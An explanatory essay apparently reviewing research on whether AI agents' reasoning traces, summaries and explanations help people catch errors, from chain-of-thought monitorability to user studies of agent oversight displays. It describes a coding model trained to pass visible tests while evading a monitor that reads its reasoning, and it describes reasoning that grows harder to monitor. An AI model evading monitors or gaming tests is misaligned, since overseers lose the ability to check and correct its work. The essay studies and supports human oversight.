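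METR argues that the looser standard is enough for catching misbehaviour. Another model, given only the problem, the reasoning and the answer, correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a hint and 96.2 per cent of those that did not. Even at these rates, false alarms would be a burden when misbehaviour is rare. If one run in 1,000 were bad and the detector did equally well on real work, in 100,000 runs it would catch about 99 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag about 3,800 others.

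Dhoot and Hao's tests on newer models support the argument. When a hint required calculation, models rarely followed it without showing the work. Even the worst model did so only 5 percentage points more often than it chose the same option with no hint. Dhoot and Hao acknowledge that some models may have ignored the hard hints because they couldn't work them out.

They also found that which tasks are hard depends on the model. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, fewer tasks will require them to write out their working. So far they mostly write it out even when they don't need to. In every combination of model and task that Dhoot and Hao tested, when the model followed a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint at least 70 per cent of the time.

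The argument is less reassuring for the traveller than for a company worried about sabotage. An agent would probably need a lot of planning to hide a long series of harmful actions from its supervisors, and some of that planning should appear in its reasoning. But an agent can prefer a flight with a "Recommended" label without any planning. Many of the choices that users would want to know about are this simple, and because the agent doesn't need to reason through them, its reasoning may not mention them.

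### What could make reasoning less informative

Korbak and colleagues list several ways that changes in training or model design could weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. Developers may reward shorter reasoning to save money. They may reward reasoning that looks acceptable, which can teach a model to leave out the objectionable parts without changing what it does. Rewarding only correct answers could let the written reasoning drift from ordinary language, and new designs might let models do more of their reasoning internally.

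Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured two of these effects in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Training GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly lowered its score for complete, readable reasoning from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training a small coding model to pass visible tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning did far more damage. The model often wrote code that failed hidden tests, and the monitor caught only 1.4 per cent of these cases.

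They then tried to repair the models by rewarding reasoning that makes the output easier to predict. For a prompt x, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and output. The reward for reasoning z with output o is

r = (1/|o|) × log [ P(o | x, z) / average of P(o | x, z_k) ]

where |o| is the length of the output and the average covers all the reasoning texts z_k produced for that prompt. Suppose the flight agent would buy the 06:15 with probability 0.9 after its own reasoning, but 0.5 on average across all the samples. The ratio is 1.8, so the reward is positive. If the reasoning made no difference to the purchase, the ratio would be 1 and the reward zero. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing what a given piece of reasoning leads to, which makes it costly to develop a private code.

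With the penalty in place, the monitor caught 37.4 per cent of the bad cases, with few false alarms. For the model trained to be brief, the method recovered 56 per cent of the lost score on one set of science questions and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in length. Developers can therefore undo some of the damage, but the monitor still missed most of the bad cases.

The evidence from the newest commercial models is less encouraging. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which treated this difficulty as reassuring for safety. In September its system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*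 (2026) reports that a technique called "recurrent depth" obscures Astra's reasoning by allowing some of it to happen outside the written sequence. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this kind of design, though the timing alone doesn't prove that it caused the decrease.

OpenAI adds that its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. It also says that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. So a model can behave better while its reasoning becomes less informative. In December the UK's AI Security Institute also reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

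### Summaries in place of the reasoning

Most users never see the text that these studies examine. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of the reasoning. The paper also studies how readers respond to such text.

Even when an agent's reasoning mentions a decisive factor, a summary of that reasoning can leave it out. If the reasoning mentioned the "Recommended" label in 80 per cent of the cases where it mattered, and the summary kept it in 70 per cent of those, the traveller would learn about the label in only 56 per cent of the cases where it mattered. She also couldn't tell whether the reasoning or the summary had left it out. Young's results show how much of a model's reasoning can be missing from the text meant for the user, although they concern final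 answers, which have less need than summaries to describe the reasoning.

Summaries also make it harder for outsiders to check a provider's claims. *Trilemma* could examine the reasoning of open-weight models only. A company that builds on a closed model, or a court investigating a disputed purchase, might depend on the provider to examine the original reasoning.

There is a reasonable argument for hiding the original reasoning from users. Korbak and colleagues point out that if users could read all of it, developers would come under pressure to train it to look safe and avoid embarrassment, which could make it less informative. Showing only a summary might therefore help keep the reasoning informative enough for the provider to monitor, while giving the traveller weaker grounds for trust. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend for or against showing the full reasoning, but they want developers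 to test how informative their models' reasoning is and publish the results.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The model doesn't write these to explain itself, so they could in principle reveal an influence that its reasoning leaves out. Okcu and colleagues used them to estimate what agents in a grid world had registered about their surroundings. Information that mattered for the task was often present in the model even when the agent failed to act on it. This helps researchers tell whether an agent overlooked a fact or registered it and still acted badly, which the log might not show.

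Finding the reason for a particular action is harder. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three tools for reading a model's activations could explain behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into it. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third breaks them down into labelled features. All three had previously helped researchers find behaviours that were trained in deliberately.

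In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When the researchers' software renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names were largely responsible.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts of such cases and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Access to the tools did not improve its predictions. The tools' output usually described both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The tool that writes descriptions produced an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues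 did not let Opus alter the activations, which might have revealed more, and the two main models they examined were fairly small.

The correct answers in this experiment came from editing prompts and rerunning the models, which cost about $1 to $2 per investigation. For now, an engineer who wants to know whether the "Recommended" label determined the traveller's purchase would do better to move the label to the 09:40 and rerun the agent than to study its activations.

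## Whether explanations help people catch an agent's errors

A faithful explanation protects the traveller only if it leads her to refuse a booking she would otherwise have approved by mistake. To measure this, researchers take work they already know to be right or wrong, show it to people, vary what appears alongside it, and count the errors people catch.

Earlier experiments used systems that give one piece of advice at a time. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's advice whether it was right or wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that people relied less on wrong advice when an explanation made the advice easier to check. The two findings are compatible because an explanation can make advice more convincing without making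 it easier to check. The second finding also fits the rule that checking is worthwhile only when its benefit outweighs the effort. An agent's trace could have either effect because it contains both checkable evidence and a lot of fluent text.

### A wrong answer about aquarium passes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI's screen shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

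In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits a year. All 12 attempts produced an answer, but 10 were wrong.

The most common problem was the price of a youth ticket. Six times the agent couldn't find it and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two people learned of this assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

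For the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed that the user was a Washington resident, the opposite of its assumption for the aquarium. The museum lists all its prices on one page, whereas the aquarium's website requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency. The assumption therefore seems to have depended on the website's layout, and nobody could guess that from the final answer.

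Some participants had doubts but didn't act on them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's own website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Others trusted the trace when it was wrong. In a pizza-ordering task, one participant believed a trace that listed three items as added to the cart when only two were there.

### Missing steps and confident wording

The aquarium answers were hard to fault partly because the agent's error was an omission. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people notice different kinds of flaw. Each of 800 online workers judged one case, made up of a picture with a short text, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour described was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing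 a detail.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Important step missing | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict and trusted the model almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. But missing steps were the most common flaw in the models' own reasoning. When six models explained their verdicts on 200 scenarios, between 56 and 68 per cent of the explanations left out something important.

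The researchers also varied how confident the reasoning sounded. Readers reported an error in 50.4 per cent of cases when it contained words like "might" and "perhaps", 47.0 per cent when the wording was neutral, and 40.5 per cent when it contained words like "definitely" and "obvious". Their trust in the model hardly changed. These averages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, which would let more real errors through, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

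These were moral judgements about a picture, which often have no agreed answer, and nobody in the study had to act on them. A missing step may be easier to notice when a reader knows what the task requires. Park and colleagues found some evidence for this when they used models as checkers. A model found 31 per cent of the missing steps when asked in general terms whether the reasoning had an error. It found 79 per cent, with no increase in false alarms, when the prompt described the kinds of error to look for. A prompt aimed only at missing steps raised this to 90 per cent, but the model then also objected to half of the sound reasoning. The people in the study were not given the same help.

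### Displaying requirements and assumptions

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried something similar with people. For their second study, they wrote three kinds of summary by hand for finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's main actions, a paragraph that justified the answer and linked to screenshots, and a "specification" with a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet and a list of assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium, the assumptions might include "the family does not live in Washington State".

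Participants used each kind of summary to judge three answers, two of them wrong. They could also read the full trace.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7 min 7 s |
| Paragraph with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9 min 2 s |

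People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that the process looked "quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. These people made the mistake of assuming that the work was good because the plan was good. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the order of the steps but not the details of how the agent carried them out.

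The gap between 39 and 65 per cent is only six answers, though, and each kind of summary came with its own questions, so the flowchart questions may have been harder. Participants also took the longest and consulted the full trace more often when they had the specification. The extra time may explain some of the extra errors they caught.

The third study, a fairer test, combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the text and screenshot that supported it, and a symbol showed whether the requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

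Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
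| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Participants caught no more wrong answers with the new display than with the old one. Judging by the averages in the paper, they caught 13 of the 24 (54 per cent) with each. They rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one, which accounts for the two extra correct judgements. The new display helped them find errors somewhat faster, but they were more confident about the errors they missed.

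These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the time saving, from −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. The interval for accuracy, from −0.52 to 0.94, is compatible with a large benefit. Free use of the web may also have hidden a difference between the displays, because many participants redid the task themselves, which someone who uses an agent to save time is unlikely to do.

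The checklist may explain the extra confidence. The researchers based it on the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. One participant complained that the display seemed "100% confident". A tick would be stronger evidence if it came from an independent check. For the travel agent, that check could compare the number of bags on the booking page with the number on the new ticket, instead of relying on the agent's note that the traveller had none.

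The list of assumptions may be more useful than this experiment could show. Each question had one official answer, but assumptions matter most when people would make different choices. Three participants disagreed with assumptions on the list and said they would have changed them if the task had been their own. If the flight agent displayed "assumes you would rather keep your bag than leave later", the traveller could correct it at once. An experiment that scores answers as right or wrong would not count that correction as catching an error.

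### Understanding a trace without judging it better

A clearer display can also help people understand an agent better without helping them judge its work. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned reasoning traces from the model DeepSeek R1 into diagrams that group the text into phases, such as a first solution and later checks. Eighteen people, most from technical fields, used two kinds of diagram and the plain text on different problems.

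With the diagrams, people wrote better summaries of how the model worked, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1.0 for plain text. They also found the work easier, and several were surprised by how much of its reasoning the model had spent rechecking an answer it already had. But they weren't noticeably faster, and they were no better at judging whether the final answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 judged it correctly with the plain text, and 17 and 16 did with the diagrams.

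The test had almost no room for improvement. In one of the three problems, readers had to work out how many clips a girl sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, which most could do without reading a trace. The result shows that better comprehension scores can't replace measuring how many errors people catch, but it leaves open whether diagrams help with harder problems.

### Taking part in the plan and the run

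People might notice more errors if they took part in the work instead of reading about it afterwards. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants and an agent running on GPT-3.5. The agent did six everyday tasks in a simulation, including repaying a credit card, booking flights and setting an alarm. All participants saw the agent's plan. Some could edit it, some could correct each action during the run, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. They all said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

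Three of the six plans had flaws. Among people who could not edit the plans, only 3 to 21 per cent distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and the group. He et al. counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. Calibrated trust averaged about 50 per cent in all four groups, the same score a participant would get by trusting every plan.

This measure is a little harsh, because a flawed plan could still work. The plan for repaying the credit card had a flaw, but the agent succeeded 78 per cent of the time unaided, so trusting the plan did most people no harm. The currency task is better evidence. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always left one transaction out. The tutorial had explained this limit, yet only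 11 to 20 per cent of people who could not edit the plan distrusted it. Even among those who could edit it, the task succeeded only 10 to 13 per cent of the time.

Editing could also spoil a good plan. The agent set the alarm correctly 95 per cent of the time when it worked alone, but this fell to 75 per cent when people edited the plan and then left the agent to carry it out. Correcting the agent's actions while it carried out the plan was more useful. In a task about a trip to Japan, the plan was sound but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 6 per cent of the time alone and 23 per cent of the time when people could step in.

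People who took part in planning were less confident about the plan, and those who took part in carrying it out were less confident about the result, but they were no better at deciding what to trust. Agents in 2026 write much better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so flawed plans should be rarer, which could also make people less likely to look for flaws. Because everyone saw a plan, the experiment did not test whether seeing one is better than seeing none.

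Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied supervision on websites designed to mislead. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box that is already ticked to share their data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others. They could stop a recording if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. The sites contained 16 kinds of dark pattern, and these are some of the results:

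| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 46% | 82% |
| Information hidden on the page | 20% | 33% |
| Compulsory registration | 40% | 25% |

Supervisors did better than people working alone on ten of the 16 dark patterns and worse on two. Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements, but in four of those the rate was 100 per cent in both conditions. Each percentage is based on about 11 people. Some of the improvement may also be due to Operator, which Tang and colleagues chose because it had avoided more dark patterns than the other five agents they tried.

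People supervising an agent avoided more of the manipulative patterns than when they worked alone, but they noticed fewer. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66 per cent of tasks, compared with 59 per cent alone. Many stopped the run as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, which protected them even if they hadn't identified the trick. They also tended to look only where the agent was working. One said of the products on a page, "I did not even see other ones."

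Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons. Tang and colleagues recommend that, before asking for approval, an agent should show which options it considered. This could reduce the narrowing of attention, but they did not test it, and the aquarium studies give some reason to doubt that a longer display would be enough.

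### Explanations that include a verdict

In one experiment, explanations helped people judge an AI planner's work more accurately. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to accept or reject plans that GPT-4o had written for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half the plans were wrong. People judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them, a statistically significant difference. Their trust in the planner did not change significantly.

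The explanations, however, told people whether the plan was right. A typical one said the plan was wrong because the robot had not moved a particular ball to a particular room. People who got an explanation read it before accepting or rejecting the plan, whereas the others learned the answer only after deciding. The experiment therefore compared being told the answer with having to work it out. More surprisingly, people still misjudged 12 per cent of the plans after being told the answer.

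The researchers prepared these explanations, which an agent usually could not supply. If the flight agent could reliably tell that a booking was wrong, it could choose a different one. The result is more relevant to a separate checker, such as software that compares the ticket with the traveller's instruction. If the checker is reliable, a plain statement of what is wrong seems to help, and people can act on it without trusting the agent more.

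Chen and colleagues also let people pick a step from which the model would rewrite its plan. With this option, people judged an average of 1.38 out of 2 plans correctly, slightly fewer than with no help, and trusted the planner slightly more. Each difference could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, people may have assumed that the revised plan was better, although the same model had written both.

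### Arguments for and against an answer

Sometimes a user can't check the work and has to rely on the explanation alone. To study this situation, Palod and colleagues gave 125 high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1. Most of the problems were too hard for the participants to solve, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong.

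One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A language model wrote the arguments afterwards, without access to the original reasoning.

Palod and colleagues measure false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

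The choir treasurer accepted 86 pieces of work, of which 14 were wrong, so her false trust was 16 per cent. It was low even though she missed 70 per cent of the errors, because most of the agent's work was good. In this experiment, however, half of the answers were wrong, so someone who guessed would have a false trust of about 50 per cent.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
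|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided group did have the lowest false trust, and it caught the most errors, 53 per cent compared with 46 per cent for the answer-only group.

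The rest of the table fits that conclusion less well. False trust was highest in the group with no explanation, so every kind of explanation lowered it. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only the answers knew too little to judge them. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave the other groups something useful. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than the answer-only group and no more wrong ones, and they made as many correct judgements as the two-sided group. Even the summary did better than the bare answer in both columns. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers.

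The two-sided version still beats the trace when accepting wrong answers is expensive. In the earlier treasurer example, redoing a good piece of work cost £10 and letting a bad one through cost £30. At those prices, the mistakes made in judging 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones would cost £1,730 with the two-sided arguments and £1,870 with the trace.

All these differences could be due to chance. The two-sided and answer-only groups each accepted 110 of 192 answers, of which 45 and 52, respectively, were wrong. A gap of seven or more wrong answers would occur about one time in three even if the arguments had no effect.

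The results also varied with how much people knew. On problems they thought they could solve with more time, false trust was 36 per cent with the two-sided arguments and 51 per cent with only the answer. On problems they couldn't solve, it was 46 per cent with the two-sided arguments and 44 per cent with the trace. Perhaps people need to know something about the subject to tell a serious objection from an empty one. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes someone might make with that kind of integral, none of which the model had made.

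People's opinions were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83 per cent of the time and the trace only 56.5 per cent. They accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they did not. Yet they made the right judgement less often when they found it helpful, 56 per cent of the time compared with 67 per cent. A company that chose its explanations by asking users what they liked could easily end up with the most persuasive kind.

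Nobody has shown that two-sided arguments work for an agent's run. Unlike an exam question, though, a run usually involves real alternatives that the agent rejected, so the case against its choice can be specific. Before the flight agent pays for the 06:15, it could add, "The case against this flight is that the 09:40 costs €73 if you leave your bag, and departs more than three hours later." The traveller can weigh that without knowing the fare rules.

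### Detection, time and confidence compared

The next table gives the results as detection rates, which are easier to compare. It leaves out the robot plans because Chen and colleagues report only the total number of correct judgements for them.

| Design | Compared with | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and assumptions, on their own | Flowchart | 39% | 65% |
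| Requirements and assumptions, linked to the trace | Ordinary trace | 54% | 54% |
| Arguments for and against | Answer only | 46% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | Answer only | 46% | 49% |
| Full reasoning trace | Answer only | 46% | 46% |
| Argument for the answer | Answer only | 46% | 42% |

No explanation that an agent could write itself has reliably raised the rate at which people detect errors. The most promising types are two-sided arguments and lists of assumptions, which both tell the user about something the agent could have done differently. The large gain in the first row disappeared when the same researchers ran a better-controlled study. A correct verdict from a separate source did improve people's judgements, as one would expect.

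Linking requirements to the trace mainly saved people time, and diagrams of reasoning traces saved them effort. Several features seem to increase people's confidence or acceptance without helping them find errors, including one-sided arguments, confident wording, and green ticks based on the agent's own claims. Confident wording made readers less likely to object, even though they didn't report more trust.

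For the traveller, catching more errors is worth far more than checking faster. Suppose again that her agent succeeds 85 per cent of the time and that a wrong booking costs her €180. If two-sided arguments do raise her detection rate by seven percentage points, they would save her 0.15 × 0.07 × €180, or €1.89 per errand. The linked display cut the average time per judgement by 12 seconds, which is worth 10 cents at €30 an hour. She would probably find a one-sided argument the most helpful explanation, but if it lowered her detection rate by four points, it would cost her €1.08 per errand.
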